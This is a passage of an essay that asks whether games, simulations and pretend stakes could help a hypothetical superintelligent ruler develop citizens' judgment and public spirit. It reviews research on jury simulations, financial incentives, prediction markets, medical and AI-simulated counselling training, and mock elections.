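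People can also be open about such reasons. Camp, another philosopher, notes in a discussion of Nguyen's work that people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. They can tell everyone this and still be annoyed when they drop a stitch. So the ruler could presumably set up a flood game, tell the players it is for their education, and still find them trying hard to win. Nguyen (2021) makes a similar point in *The opacity of play* about competitive sport, where the best way to help an opponent develop is often to forget that aim for a while and try to beat them.

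This reply has limits, some of which Nguyen grants. He claims only that complete absorption is possible and sometimes happens, and he thinks much everyday play is more mixed. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Adrian Currie, friends are playing a silly party game until a rich guest offers the winner a collection of Fabergé eggs. They become serious and stop having fun. If a prize can change the mood of a game, the aim of making players better citizens probably can too, and the flood game might start to feel like an obligation.

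Suits's definition also requires players to take part voluntarily. A ruler can make people attend a game but cannot make them take up its goal. Those who volunteer may be people who would have gone to council meetings anyway. Elster similarly worries that when political discussion demands a lot of its participants, those who persist come disproportionately from privileged groups.

### Who decides the rules of marbles

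Chess players follow rules that already exist, but people who govern themselves have to make rules and sometimes change them. Children do this too. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and his colleagues asked boys how to play marbles, whether they could invent a new rule, and whether it would be fair. Younger boys thought the rules came from adults and that nobody could change them, though they often broke them in play. From about the age of ten, boys increasingly thought of rules as agreements among the players. They felt bound by the rules but thought they could change them if they persuaded the others.

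Piaget explains the difference by the kind of respect involved. Young children respect adults one-sidedly, and for them doing right means doing what an adult wants. An adult's rule seems to them like a fact of nature, so they must have a bath before bed just as the sun must shine by day. Piaget thinks adult authority of this kind can even strengthen a child's *egocentrism*, his term for failing to separate one's own point of view from other people's. Equals have to cooperate, so they keep comparing their point of view with someone else's, and Piaget thinks this is how children come to treat rules as their own.

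The stakes in marbles are tiny, but the players have complete authority over the rules. Piaget adds that boys gave up the game by their mid-teens, so twelve- and thirteen-year-olds had no older players above them. He thought they discovered their independence sooner than they would have if people kept playing until eighteen. If he is right, a ruler that wants people to learn to make rules might do well to set up an activity and then leave them to it. Staying to help could hinder their learning, because the ruler would always be the most senior participant.

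Piaget allows that an adult can have the same good effect on a child as other children do, if the two discuss things as equals and find things out together. A superintelligent ruler might try this, but it would have to persuade people that they could sometimes be right when it was wrong, and this might not be true.

Piaget's evidence does not establish his explanation. He compared boys of different ages, and the older boys had had more years of growth and schooling as well as more play with equals. To separate these causes, he would have needed to compare boys of the same age who had played under different kinds of authority. He acknowledged that systematic research on how parents treat their children was lacking, and relied instead on sources such as novels, an autobiography and watching families on trains on Sunday evenings. His observations of marble players do show that people can make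 and revise rules together without anything important at stake. They are weaker evidence of how the boys learned to do this, or of whether it made them better at making public decisions, such as settling a town's taxes.

### Games where nothing needs doing

John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people could live well among games after machines had taken over the necessary work. He calls this a virtual utopia, mainly because the stakes are trivial compared with those of earning a living or staying alive. It need not involve computer simulations. Danaher draws on Suits, who imagined a world where people have everything they need and spend their time playing games. He thinks such people could still develop skills, achieve difficult things and make friends, even though the results of their games would be of no use to anybody.

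Bostrom's "artificial purpose" in *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a similar idea. A golfer who wants to get round the course by his own efforts cannot ask a robot to do it for him. Bostrom also thinks that people's ties to one another and to their traditions could give them tasks they could not hand over to machines. A family cooking its grandparents' recipes to honour them may feel that a meal cooked by a machine does not count.

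Danaher and Bostrom suggest an answer for the councillor who wonders why she should bother, though neither is trying to show that golfers become good citizens. The townspeople may want the plan for the quay to be *their* plan, and the ruler cannot give them that by drawing up a better one. That gives the council a purpose other than education or efficiency. Mill's premise that people think hard only for some practical use then seems too narrow, because they can also care about deciding for themselves.

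This works for the quay, but is more troubling for the flood wall. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole makes things harder only for himself, whereas a flood committee that refuses the best available plan because its members enjoy planning, or want the wall to be their own work, makes things worse for other people. Suits's players can accept inefficient means because they care little about the goal apart from the game. Someone with public spirit cares whether her neighbours' houses flood, so she can't treat the wall as a game without setting some of that public spirit aside.

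### People outside the game

Games can plausibly train particular skills and give people practice in making rules together, regardless of who sets them up or why. It is more doubtful that they can develop practical judgment. Nguyen observes that players are usually told exactly what they are supposed to achieve, and he thinks the relief this brings is one of the great pleasures of games. He says it is much easier to point to an elegant chess move than to an elegant act of governance. A flood game that awards a point for every dry house leaves out the hardest question of how many dry houses the quay is worth. A designer could remove the score and let the players argue over what counts as success, but the game would then lose some of the clarity that makes it absorbing.

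Nguyen does think games can help people develop. Someone who plays many kinds can practise different ways of pursuing a goal and learn to move between them. He also wants players to get used to stepping back from a single goal and questioning it, because outside games they must balance many considerations at once. Councillors would need this ability. But Nguyen bases these claims on philosophical argument and his own experience of playing, and he does not measure whether players gain these benefits.

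Nguyen's distinction between relaxation and love helps explain why public spirit is harder still. People often can't relax while thinking about their need to relax, so a game helps by giving them something else to think about. But following the philosopher Michael Stocker, he says that a person who pursues love for his own pleasure is not really in love. Even if he forgot that motive for an evening, it would still be his reason. Public spirit seems closer to love. A man who helps his neighbours only to become a better person, and would stop if it wasn't working, doesn't yet care much about them.

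But this difficulty concerns the participant's motive, and the designer's motive may be harmless. A woman might introduce two friends because she thinks they would make each other happy, and even tell them so. If they fall in love, her reason for introducing them doesn't make their love any less real. Similarly, a ruler could openly bring people together in the hope that they would come to care for one another.

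However, the two friends do need each other to fall in love with. A game provides real teammates and opponents, and players may grow fond of them, but the farmers downstream are only counters on the board. A player who defends the farmers fiercely all evening has taken on a disposable end, which she will drop when the game is over, whereas public spirit has to last beyond the game.

A game about other people's troubles may not direct players' attention to those people either. Nguyen describes *Sign*, a role-playing game based on deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language in the 1970s. Each player has something important to tell the others and must do so silently, using signs the players invent during the game. He found it intense and surprisingly emotional. But he says that at the peak of the game he was busy inventing signs, not imagining himself in another world or reflecting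 on what he had learned about society. This is one player's account of one session, and other players may come away thinking about the children.

Players can overlook even the other people at the table. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge worries that someone fully absorbed in winning has no motive, during the game, to adjust to how the others feel. Nguyen replies that players can stop focusing on winning from time to time. He does this when he notices that a beginner is miserable and goes easier on them. This may be useful practice in being considerate, though again only towards the people in the room.

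Debate might develop people more than playing a game does. In his discussion of Habermas, Elster says that people in a public debate cannot easily defend a plan by saying it suits them. They have to appeal to the common good, and if they do this for long enough they may come to mean it. The same could happen in a council that a ruler had set up purely for training. Elster sees some merit in this argument about debate, but he warns that people also tend to sincerely adopt whatever theory of the common good benefits them. The flood game removes this temptation because no player stands to gain or lose a house. The players can therefore easily recommend giving up the sixty lowest-lying houses, but they get no practice in recommending it when one of the houses is their own.

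## Do people judge differently when the consequences are pretend?

Mill's prediction depends on his claim that most people will not think hard when their thinking can have no effect. Researchers can test that claim fairly directly by giving some people a problem with real consequences and others the same problem with pretend ones. Psychologists have tried this with juries, and economists with puzzles and gambles.

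### Verdicts on imaginary defendants

Mill and Tocqueville thought jury service educated people. Psychologists usually study juries by simulating them, with volunteers who read or watch a trial and then give a verdict on a defendant who doesn't exist. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, looked for studies that tested whether such volunteers would have judged a real defendant differently, and found only five.

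Such tests are hard to run with real juries, because no judge would let researchers tell jurors that their verdict was only an exercise. Most researchers therefore tell some participants that an invented case is real and that their verdict will count, and tell the rest that it is an exercise. Everyone gets the same evidence, so any difference in verdicts between the groups should come from what people believe about the consequences. None of the participants has decision authority, though some think they do.

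Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, ran three experiments of this kind. The defendant was a student accused of stealing an exam and sharing the questions. In all three, participants who thought the case was real convicted more often than those who knew it was an exercise. The first experiment varied how attractive the defendant's character seemed. This affected the punishments both groups recommended, but it affected verdicts only among participants who knew it was an exercise. The second varied his looks, which made no difference to either group. In the third, participants who thought the case was real remembered more of the evidence.

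These results mostly favour Mill, since people who thought their verdict mattered took in more and, when judging guilt, ignored something irrelevant. But the participants were students earning extra credit in a psychology course, and they had good reason to suspect a trick. Bornstein and McCabe point out that Wilson and Donnerstein reported no check on whether the students believed the story. Disbelief would more probably have hidden a difference than created one, so this weakens the result but does not refute it.

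The other four studies, as Bornstein and McCabe describe them, had mixed results. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel (1974) were the only researchers to use actual trials. At each of ten criminal trials in Illinois, two extra juries sat in the courtroom throughout, received the usual juror's fee and deliberated separately, knowing that their verdicts would change nothing. They tended to convict more often than the real juries, the opposite of Wilson and Donnerstein's finding. However, lawyers had helped to choose the real juries, while one of the extra juries came straight from the pool and the other consisted of people the lawyers had rejected. The juries therefore differed in more than the consequences of their verdicts, and there were only ten trials.

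Norbert Kerr and colleagues (1979) ran the best-checked of the laboratory comparisons and took the most trouble to make their story convincing. They told student jurors that a university was trying out a new disciplinary system, and that the case had come from another campus because of the publicity there. They excused one juror, really an actor, who said she had read about it in the campus newspaper. Another actor, in a coat and tie, reminded everyone how important their task was. Only 7 of the 108 jurors wrote anything that suggested suspicion or confusion, and the jurors rated their decision as more important to the defendant than did those who knew the case was an exercise. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their verdicts, recommended sentences, deliberation time or how sure they had to be before convicting, and this counts against Mill.

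David Suggs and John Berman (1979) ran the study closest to the river town's advisory vote. They told some students that the head of a department wanted their views on a real plagiarism case but might not follow them, and told others that the case was hypothetical. On average the two groups recommended equally severe penalties. But the students who thought they were giving real advice became more lenient when they heard testimony about mitigating circumstances, while the same testimony made no reliable difference to the others. Of the students who thought their advice was real, 64% doubted that it would have any impact, so even a slim chance of influence may be enough to make people attend to the particulars of a case, which is more than Mill would have expected of an advisory vote.

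In the remaining study, by Martin Kaplan and Sharon Krupa (1986), students judged someone accused of cheating in an exam they had all taken. When the evidence was weak and the students controlled the punishment, those who thought the case was real were more likely to convict. Kaplan and Krupa suggested that the students had a personal interest in the case, and may have lowered their standard of proof because somebody might have got out of an exam they had to sit. If so, real consequences made these jurors care more and judge less fairly. Personal interest could also make people in a town judge less fairly when they decide whose land to flood.

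So the verdicts changed in both directions or not at all, and Bornstein and McCabe conclude that there is no consensus. The idea that pretend jurors pay less attention to the details of a case has slightly more support, but from two studies with doubtful cover stories. It probably matters little that so many participants were students. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults as mock jurors, and only five found an overall difference in verdicts.

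### Trying harder and doing better

Nobody knows the right verdict in most trials, so jury studies can rarely show whether real consequences make people more accurate. Puzzles, which have known answers, are better for testing this. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people were paid for doing well, often comparing some pay with none. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance. But it often made the results less scattered, probably because fewer people answered thoughtlessly.

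Payment helped most on tasks where people could do better simply by working harder. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 checks an auditor might make. Those who earned money for each item they remembered worked about three minutes longer than those paid a flat fee, and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When they only had to recognise the items on a new list, the group paid per item scored 16.3 and the flat-fee group 15.8, so the extra work helped very little.

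Trying harder can also make people's judgments worse. In another experiment, people predicted which students would win honours. They had a simple formula that they knew was right 70% of the time. Those with nothing to gain generally followed it and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents per correct answer tended to rely on their own judgment instead and got 63%. Townspeople whose own kitchens could flood might be similarly tempted to overrule a good forecast.

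Most of these studies paid participants little, so they leave open whether people would reason better with a lot at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two more for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant earned in a month.

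People are known to get these questions wrong. Some had a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Others were about how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the test detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 positive results are correct, so the chance is about 8%. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. A flood committee that trusted every alarm from an oversensitive river gauge would make the same mistake.

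The table compares the two bonuses, with effort, measured by time, kept apart from accuracy.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Correct with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Chance of illness or other rare event, given as percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| The same kind of problem, given as numbers of people, with a diagram | 52% | 25% | 33% |
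| Logic puzzle about numbered and coloured cards | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| The same logic, about checking drinkers' ages in a bar | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students spent about 39% longer on average when the large bonus was at stake, but only the improvement in the first row of the table is statistically reliable. In another task, they compared quantities, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with an arbitrary number derived from their year of birth, and then estimated each quantity. They took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the arbitrary number shifted their estimates just as much. Across the five tasks in the table, accuracy was about three percentage points lower with no bonus than with the small one. Even that difference may reflect practice, since everyone answered the questions with no bonus first.

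A group of 68 economists and Harvard students had expected larger gains. They predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter when the small bonus replaced the flat fee, and by about another quarter with the large bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that people mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder did not easily help them find it.

Their figures also show how much presentation matters. Students offered the small bonus did more than twice as well on the problems about rare events when these were presented as numbers of people with a diagram, and three times as well on the logic puzzle when it was about drinkers in a bar. Making the bonus a hundred times larger had no comparable effect. This supports the case for simulations, because a ruler can design a clear exercise without exposing anyone to serious loss.

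Experience may also make up for missing stakes. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which committees of five chose a policy, and each member earned more the closer the policy was to their own preference. Raising the rate from a few cents to a dollar or more hardly changed the average decision but made decisions much less scattered. In a later study of committees, experience had about as much effect as that hundredfold rise in pay. The river town could give its committees a lot of experience on the computer model.

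### Pretend risks and pretend generosity

Puzzles leave out much of what a council does, such as deciding how much risk to accept and who should give something up. For these decisions, pretend choices are a less reliable guide to real ones.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Participants picked it about five times, so they were a little cautious.

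Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes. People became far more careful when the larger prizes were real, but chose much as before when they were imaginary. At ninety times the original amounts, the riskier lottery paid $346.50 or $9, and participants picked the safer lottery an average of 5.3 times for pretend money and 7.2 times for cash. Six of the eighteen people who faced this choice for cash refused any chance of getting only $9.

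Participants had chosen between the small lotteries before they faced the large real ones, so critics pointed out that the order might explain part of the difference. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury (2005) gave each new participant only one version. Multiplying real prizes by twenty raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying pretend prizes by twenty raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. People seem not to foresee how cautious they will be when the money is real.

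Floods involve losses rather than prizes. In another experiment, Laury and Holt found that with pretend money, more than half of the people who played safe over gains would gamble to avoid a loss, but far fewer did so when they could lose real cash. The town's cheap embankment is roughly this sort of gamble, since it might spare people the certain cost of buying out sixty houses. Players using the computer model may therefore find the embankment more attractive than they would if their own street depended on it.

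However, Bornstein and McCabe discuss an experiment by Anton Kühberger and colleagues in which people's choices changed with the size of the payoff but not with whether it was real. Greater caution is also not necessarily better judgment, because these lotteries have no right answer. Still, people who have only taken pretend risks may be wrong about what they would do with real ones, and they have had no practice at deciding while frightened.

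Camerer and Hogarth report that when people divide a sum of money between themselves and somebody else, they usually keep substantially more if the money is real. In a study of shopping, 31% of people said they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator, but only 9% of people bought one when they had to pay. Camerer and Hogarth think that people can make themselves look good in pretend choices without spending anything, and that real money brings their choices closer to what they would really do.

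A ruler who watched the townspeople vote for higher flood taxes in the computer model would therefore overestimate their public spirit. The townspeople might overestimate it too, because being generous with imaginary money can make people feel public-spirited even though they have given up nothing.

### Forecasting for play money

Forecasting contests are a middle case, because the rewards can be pretend while the events are real. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of how likely the event is. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money market with a play-money one over a season of American football and found that the play-money market did just as well. According to the economist Siemroth, the researchers also entered both markets' prices in a forecasting tournament,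 where they finished 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000 entrants.

Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money market, recalls in a 2026 article in the Jewish World Review that it gave very modest cash prizes to the best performers, so the stakes were low rather than absent. Players could also see how well they were doing, and pride in a good score may have partly replaced money as a motive.

More recent studies compare large stakes with small ones. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 American presidential election by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so lower scores are better. Four markets with no cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three poll-based forecasting models scored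 between 0.241 and 0.252.

But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports nearly the reverse from Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang's study of more than 2,500 markets in the same election cycle. By their measure, PredictIt was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, neither of which had such a cap. The measures differ. Clinton and Huang counted how many markets did better than chance, whereas Crane and Strumpf's scores above follow a single race from day to day. Any forecaster who leaned towards Trump throughout would have scored well on that race, whatever the reason for leaning that way. These two studies make it hard to conclude that larger stakes improve forecasts.

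Crane and Strumpf also used trading records supplied by Kalshi. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and Crane and Strumpf think these trades most resembled political expression. Among people who made more than a hundred trades, the politics of their home area was unrelated to the side they took. Perhaps people with little at stake use a forecast to cheer for their side. But the traders chose how often to trade, and the frequent traders may have been more detached to begin with.

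Those frequent traders accounted for 93% of the money, so they largely set the price. A market can therefore predict well even if most participants have hardly thought about the question. A town vote, by contrast, counts everybody equally, and a ruler who wants to develop all the townspeople cannot use the accuracy of the market price to judge whether they have developed.

Still, the ruler could run a play-money market on how high the actual river will rise next spring. Nobody would lose a house over a bad forecast, but players could check their forecasts against the river instead of having to trust the ruler's model. They would practice judging what is likely to happen, but not deciding what the town should do about it.

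### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

The experiments suggest that pretend consequences do little harm to reasoning about a hard problem, or to forecasting when someone scores the forecasts. They do more harm when a task is dull and rewards patience, and possibly when a decision depends on the details of one person's case. They seem to do the most harm to choices about risk and sacrifice. An exercise is therefore better for working out how a river behaves than for finding out what people would give up for their neighbours.

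None of these studies measures lasting development. They record how people judged a case, answered a question or priced a contract at the time, not whether doing so with real consequences left them more capable a year later. Camerer and Hogarth say that experiments on payment capture only short-run effects, with people's skills more or less fixed. Outside the laboratory, someone with an incentive to do better can take a class, ask for advice or practise, and the benefits of that incentive may build up over years.

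The experiments also begin after the point where Mill expected most people to drop out. A student who has come to a laboratory in Nairobi will probably attempt the question on the screen whatever it pays, but Mill was worried about people who would never attempt it. Camerer and Hogarth note that people who volunteer for experiments tend to enjoy this sort of effort already. If the river town's exercise were open to everyone, those who came might reason as well as any real council while most of the town stayed at home.

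## Do abilities practised in simulations carry over to real tasks?

The philosopher John Dewey, in *Moral Principles in Education* (1909), describes a swimming school that drilled its pupils in the movements but never had them go into the water. One of the young men, asked what he did when he finally got into the water, said that he sank.

Dewey was criticising ordinary schools, which he thought tried to give children habits for a social life they never took part in. "The only way to prepare for social life is to engage in social life," he wrote. If he is right, townspeople who have only practised on the computer model will fail when a real flood comes. He also distinguished moral ideas, which affect how a person behaves, from ideas *about* morality, which may no more change a person's behaviour than facts about Egyptian archaeology.

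Dewey still wanted schools, but he wanted each one to become a small community with real work to do, so he did not object to a setting just because adults had arranged it. His swimming story also doesn't show that practice must carry all the risks of the real task. The pupils needed to practise in water, but they could have learned to swim at little risk in a shallow pool with a rail and no current. People designing a simulation therefore need to work out which parts of the real task they can safely leave out.

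### Mannequins and patients

Medicine is a good test case because many trainees practise on simulators and researchers can then watch them treat patients. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of 35,226 trainees who had practised on mannequins, plastic models, virtual-reality machines, animals or cadavers. These studies compared simulation with no training, either by using a control group or by testing the same people before and after. *Comparative effectiveness of technology-enhanced simulation versus other instructional methods* (Cook, Brydges and colleagues, 2012) combined 92 studies that compared simulation with other kinds of teaching.

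The table gives the benefit of simulation in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in a group typically differ. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 is a large one. An effect of 0.8 puts the average trainee ahead of about 79% of the people without the training.

| Outcome | Against no training, all studies | Against no training, randomised trials | Against other teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
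| Knowledge, usually a written test | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Technique in a test setting | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Finished result in a test setting | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Technique with real patients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77, but possibly zero |
| Effects on the patients | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36, but possibly zero |

The results from test settings overstate how effective simulators are, because trainees usually took the test on the same simulator they had practised on. Only 14% of the measures of technique came from a different one. To a large extent, these studies show that people who practise on a simulator get better at using that simulator.

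Results with real patients are a fairer test, and they show that skills practised in simulation generally carry over, at least for medical procedures. Trainees who had practised on simulators worked noticeably better with patients than trainees who had not, including in the randomised trials. The effects on the patients themselves, such as fewer complications, were smaller, which is unsurprising because a patient's recovery depends on much more than one trainee's technique.

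But the skills trainees learned may not have carried over to other procedures. Seven studies of technique found that simulation had a negative effect. In two of them, trainees practised one procedure, such as removing a gallbladder, and were tested on another, such as removing an appendix. Similarly, a town that became good at planning for floods might be no better at running its schools.

Simulation also has a smaller advantage over other kinds of teaching than over no teaching. In a commentary for AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, Cook writes that simulation is "as good as, but perhaps not substantially better than, other approaches."

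The most useful comparison for the river town is between learning in simulations and learning through real tasks, which nursing schools have tested. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 studies in which some students learned from simulations and others learned the same skills with real patients. The simulation students did better by 0.96, possibly because ward staff have to put the patient first, while a teacher can build a simulation around whatever the student most needs to practise.

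This result strongly supports the case for a superintelligent ruler, but it should be discounted somewhat. The studies measured exam scores and ratings of competence, not what later happened to patients. Some of the exams were themselves staged exercises, which probably favoured students trained that way. The spread of results also suggests that some small studies with disappointing findings are missing. Prothero and colleagues conclude only that simulation may be as good as teaching with patients.

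Airlines rely on simulators even more heavily. An experienced pilot who is switching to a new type of airliner can do nearly all the training in a simulator, and their first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers, with a training captain in the next seat. Engineers can measure how an airliner responds to its controls and reproduce that response closely in a simulator, but nobody has comparable measurements of how a town will respond to a plan to buy out sixty houses.

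### What a simulator has to resemble

Medical evidence suggests that a superintelligent ruler would mostly be wasting effort by making a virtual river look and sound exactly like the real one. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate simulators with simple ones for teaching trainees to recognise sounds through a stethoscope, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds helped, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate kind, and the average difference was only 1% to 2%.

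*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* recommends that medical teachers abandon the term "fidelity" because it can mean either that a simulator looks like the real thing or that it works like the real thing in the ways the task depends on. The article considers the second more important. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* finds that making a simulation more faithful does not always help people use their skills on the job.

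So the town might learn as much from a flood exercise on squared paper as from one with a virtual river, as long as the budget can run out, the forecasts are sometimes wrong, and some owners of low-lying houses refuse to sell. The virtual river might still attract more people. But Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning* cites a pilot study in which immersive video motivated students without improving their exam scores.

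A simulation usually also needs to show people what they did wrong. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes an earlier review of computer-simulated patients, which found better results from programs that offered both practice and feedback. But in Cook and colleagues' 2011 review, studies with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects. Cook and colleagues had expected the opposite, and warned that the studies differed in many other ways. A better test is to give two groups the same simulation but only one group feedback.

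### Practising with artificial people

Researchers have recently run this test with AI systems playing the people trainees need to talk to. These skills are closer to political skills than surgical skills are, because the other person can be evasive, upset or unwilling to take advice.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise by text with an AI patient, either with or without AI feedback. The feedback identified and explained strengths and weaknesses in each message and suggested a better reply. Software rated how well each counsellor did in a conversation with an AI patient before the practice session and in another after it.

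The counsellors who received feedback asked more good questions and more often reflected back what the patient had told them. Those who practised alone did not improve at either, and the share of their messages that showed strong empathy fell by nearly ten percentage points. The change in empathy differed by 0.72 standard deviations between the two groups.

Louie and colleagues suggest that the AI patients' behaviour caused this. The patients were sceptical when counsellors offered solutions, and both groups of counsellors made fewer inappropriate suggestions. But the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cool replies, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to stay warm. If the people in the town's computer model never object to how the council speaks to them, the councillors may learn not to bother with courtesy.

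The counsellors who practised alone also became more confident in their ability to listen and ask questions. They had underrated themselves before practising and slightly overrated themselves afterwards. Practice can therefore make people feel more able to act while an ability they need is getting worse.

A larger experiment also found that feedback accounted for most of the improvement. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans to comfort AI partners who described troubles such as losing a job or a parent. Each person had three short conversations. Only 2.9% of those who got no help between conversations improved by more than chance could explain. The share was 9.0% among those who watched two short instructional videos, 21.6% among those who had an AI coach, and 26.3% among those who had both.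 Even with coaching, most people showed no reliable improvement, though the experiment took only about twenty minutes.

People were also poor judges of how well they had done. After their conversations, 87% said they had clearly shown that they understood their partner's feelings, but the AI system that scored the conversations rated only 9% as having done so. People who described themselves as more empathetic were no better at expressing empathy. Kumar and colleagues say they were teaching people to express the concern they already felt, not to feel more. A ruler could presumably teach the expression of public spirit in the same way, and the townspeople would learn to speak movingly about the farmers downstream whether or not they cared about them.

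Both experiments tested people only on more AI partners, so neither shows that anyone became better at comforting a human being. Because the later partners had different stories, the experiments come closer to testing transfer than a repeat of the same exercise would, but the task was still very different from comforting a distressed neighbour in person.

Learners may not know which kind of practice helps them, either. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks. After each session with an AI patient, the software randomly chose how the student would review it. Students found it most useful to compare their replies line by line with an AI system's suggestions, rating this 5.9 out of 7, against 4.6 for simply thinking over the session. Yet they asked fewer good questions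 in the session after this exercise. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying out techniques that the software did not measure. That is possible, but a student's satisfaction is not enough to show that the exercise worked.

Students in the trial did not usually just copy the more capable AI system, which is somewhat encouraging. Of the 17 times they reconsidered a reply after seeing the AI system's version, they kept their own twice, copied the AI system's five times, and combined the two ten times. However, when the software asked them to reflect on a session as a whole, they did so after only 1 session in 48. These were graduate students training for a profession, and townspeople with jobs and children may be even less inclined to reflect on what they could have done better after a simulated flood.

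### Mock elections and real ones

There are fewer good trials of civic education, and they measure different outcomes. Some measure test scores, others measure what students say they intend to do, and very few measure what students later did.

Simulations can probably improve test scores. In a randomised trial that Anna Saavedra and colleagues published in 2021, some American high-school students took a government course built around projects such as simulated elections and court cases. They did better in the national Advanced Placement exam than students who took the usual course. Their teachers had also received extra training, which may explain part of the difference.

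Many schools hold mock elections at about the time of a real one. *Tuning in to formal politics* (Borge, 2017) studied Norwegian students around the parliamentary election of 2013. Those who had voted in a mock election were much more willing to vote in real ones, even after Borge allowed for differences in their backgrounds, though students who say they are willing to vote may not do so. The students who voted in a mock election were also probably more interested in politics already, and Borge could not compare them with students at schools without mock elections because every upper-secondary school in Norway holds one.

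Sweden offers a better comparison, because only some schools hold mock elections and researchers have digitised the electoral rolls. Öhrvall and Oskarsson (2018), in *Practice Makes Voters?*, looked up whether about 820,000 people had voted in the 2010 parliamentary election. All of them had been at an upper-secondary school during that election or one of the previous three. The schools that held mock elections received ballot papers and voting booths, and the organisers wanted the elections to be as realistic as possible.

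People from these schools were 0.9 percentage points more likely to vote. But the schools also had students with better grades and somewhat better-off parents. Once Öhrvall and Oskarsson allowed for such differences, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Their results are consistent with a true effect of about half a point at most. They also found no effect in the 2009 European election, although fewer than half of Swedes voted in it and turnout could therefore have risen more. They found no effect among students from poorer families, whom mock elections might have been expected to help most.

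The study was not randomised, and the researchers knew which schools had held mock elections but not which students had voted in them, though about seven in ten did. Still, it is by far the largest test of whether a civic simulation changes conduct, and the mock elections made almost no difference.

The students may still have gained knowledge, confidence or a stronger sense of civic duty. Öhrvall and Oskarsson cite evaluations of Danish mock elections, which found that students learned more about politics and felt more able to understand it. They also describe a randomised trial of election-based lessons in American high schools, where students reported feeling better able to cast an informed vote and having a stronger sense of civic duty. These findings are compatible with the Swedish result, because people can know how to vote, feel able to do it and agree that everybody should, but still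 not vote.

Simulation looks much better in medicine partly because a surgeon who has practised on a plastic abdomen will operate on patients anyway as part of the job. The training only has to make the surgeon better at it, whereas a citizen first has to decide to turn up. The mock election mostly gave practice at putting a ballot paper in an envelope, and a lack of that practice is unlikely to be why a young Swede doesn't vote.

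### Practising under pressure

Holt and Laury's lottery experiments suggested that a town that has practised calmly may decide differently in a real flood. One remedy is to practise under pressure. The Dutch researcher Raôul Oudejans tried this with 17 police officers, who at first shot less accurately at an opponent who could fire back with marking cartridges than at cardboard targets. After three one-hour sessions, the officers who had trained against such an opponent shot as accurately under fire as they did at cardboard, while those who had trained only on cardboard still lost as much accuracy under fire as before.

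This was a small experiment, and the final test used the same kind of opponent as the training. But it suggests that people can get used to pressure without facing the full danger, since marking cartridges sting but don't kill as bullets do. The ruler could try something similar by broadcasting the flood exercise or fining the losing team.

An audience or a fine would be an odd substitute for what a councillor faces, however, because it makes people nervous about themselves. Practice might teach them to think clearly when their own money or reputation is at risk, but a councillor deciding whether to send water onto the farms downstream ought to be worried about the farmers. No study here shows that getting used to worrying about oneself prepares anyone for worrying about others.

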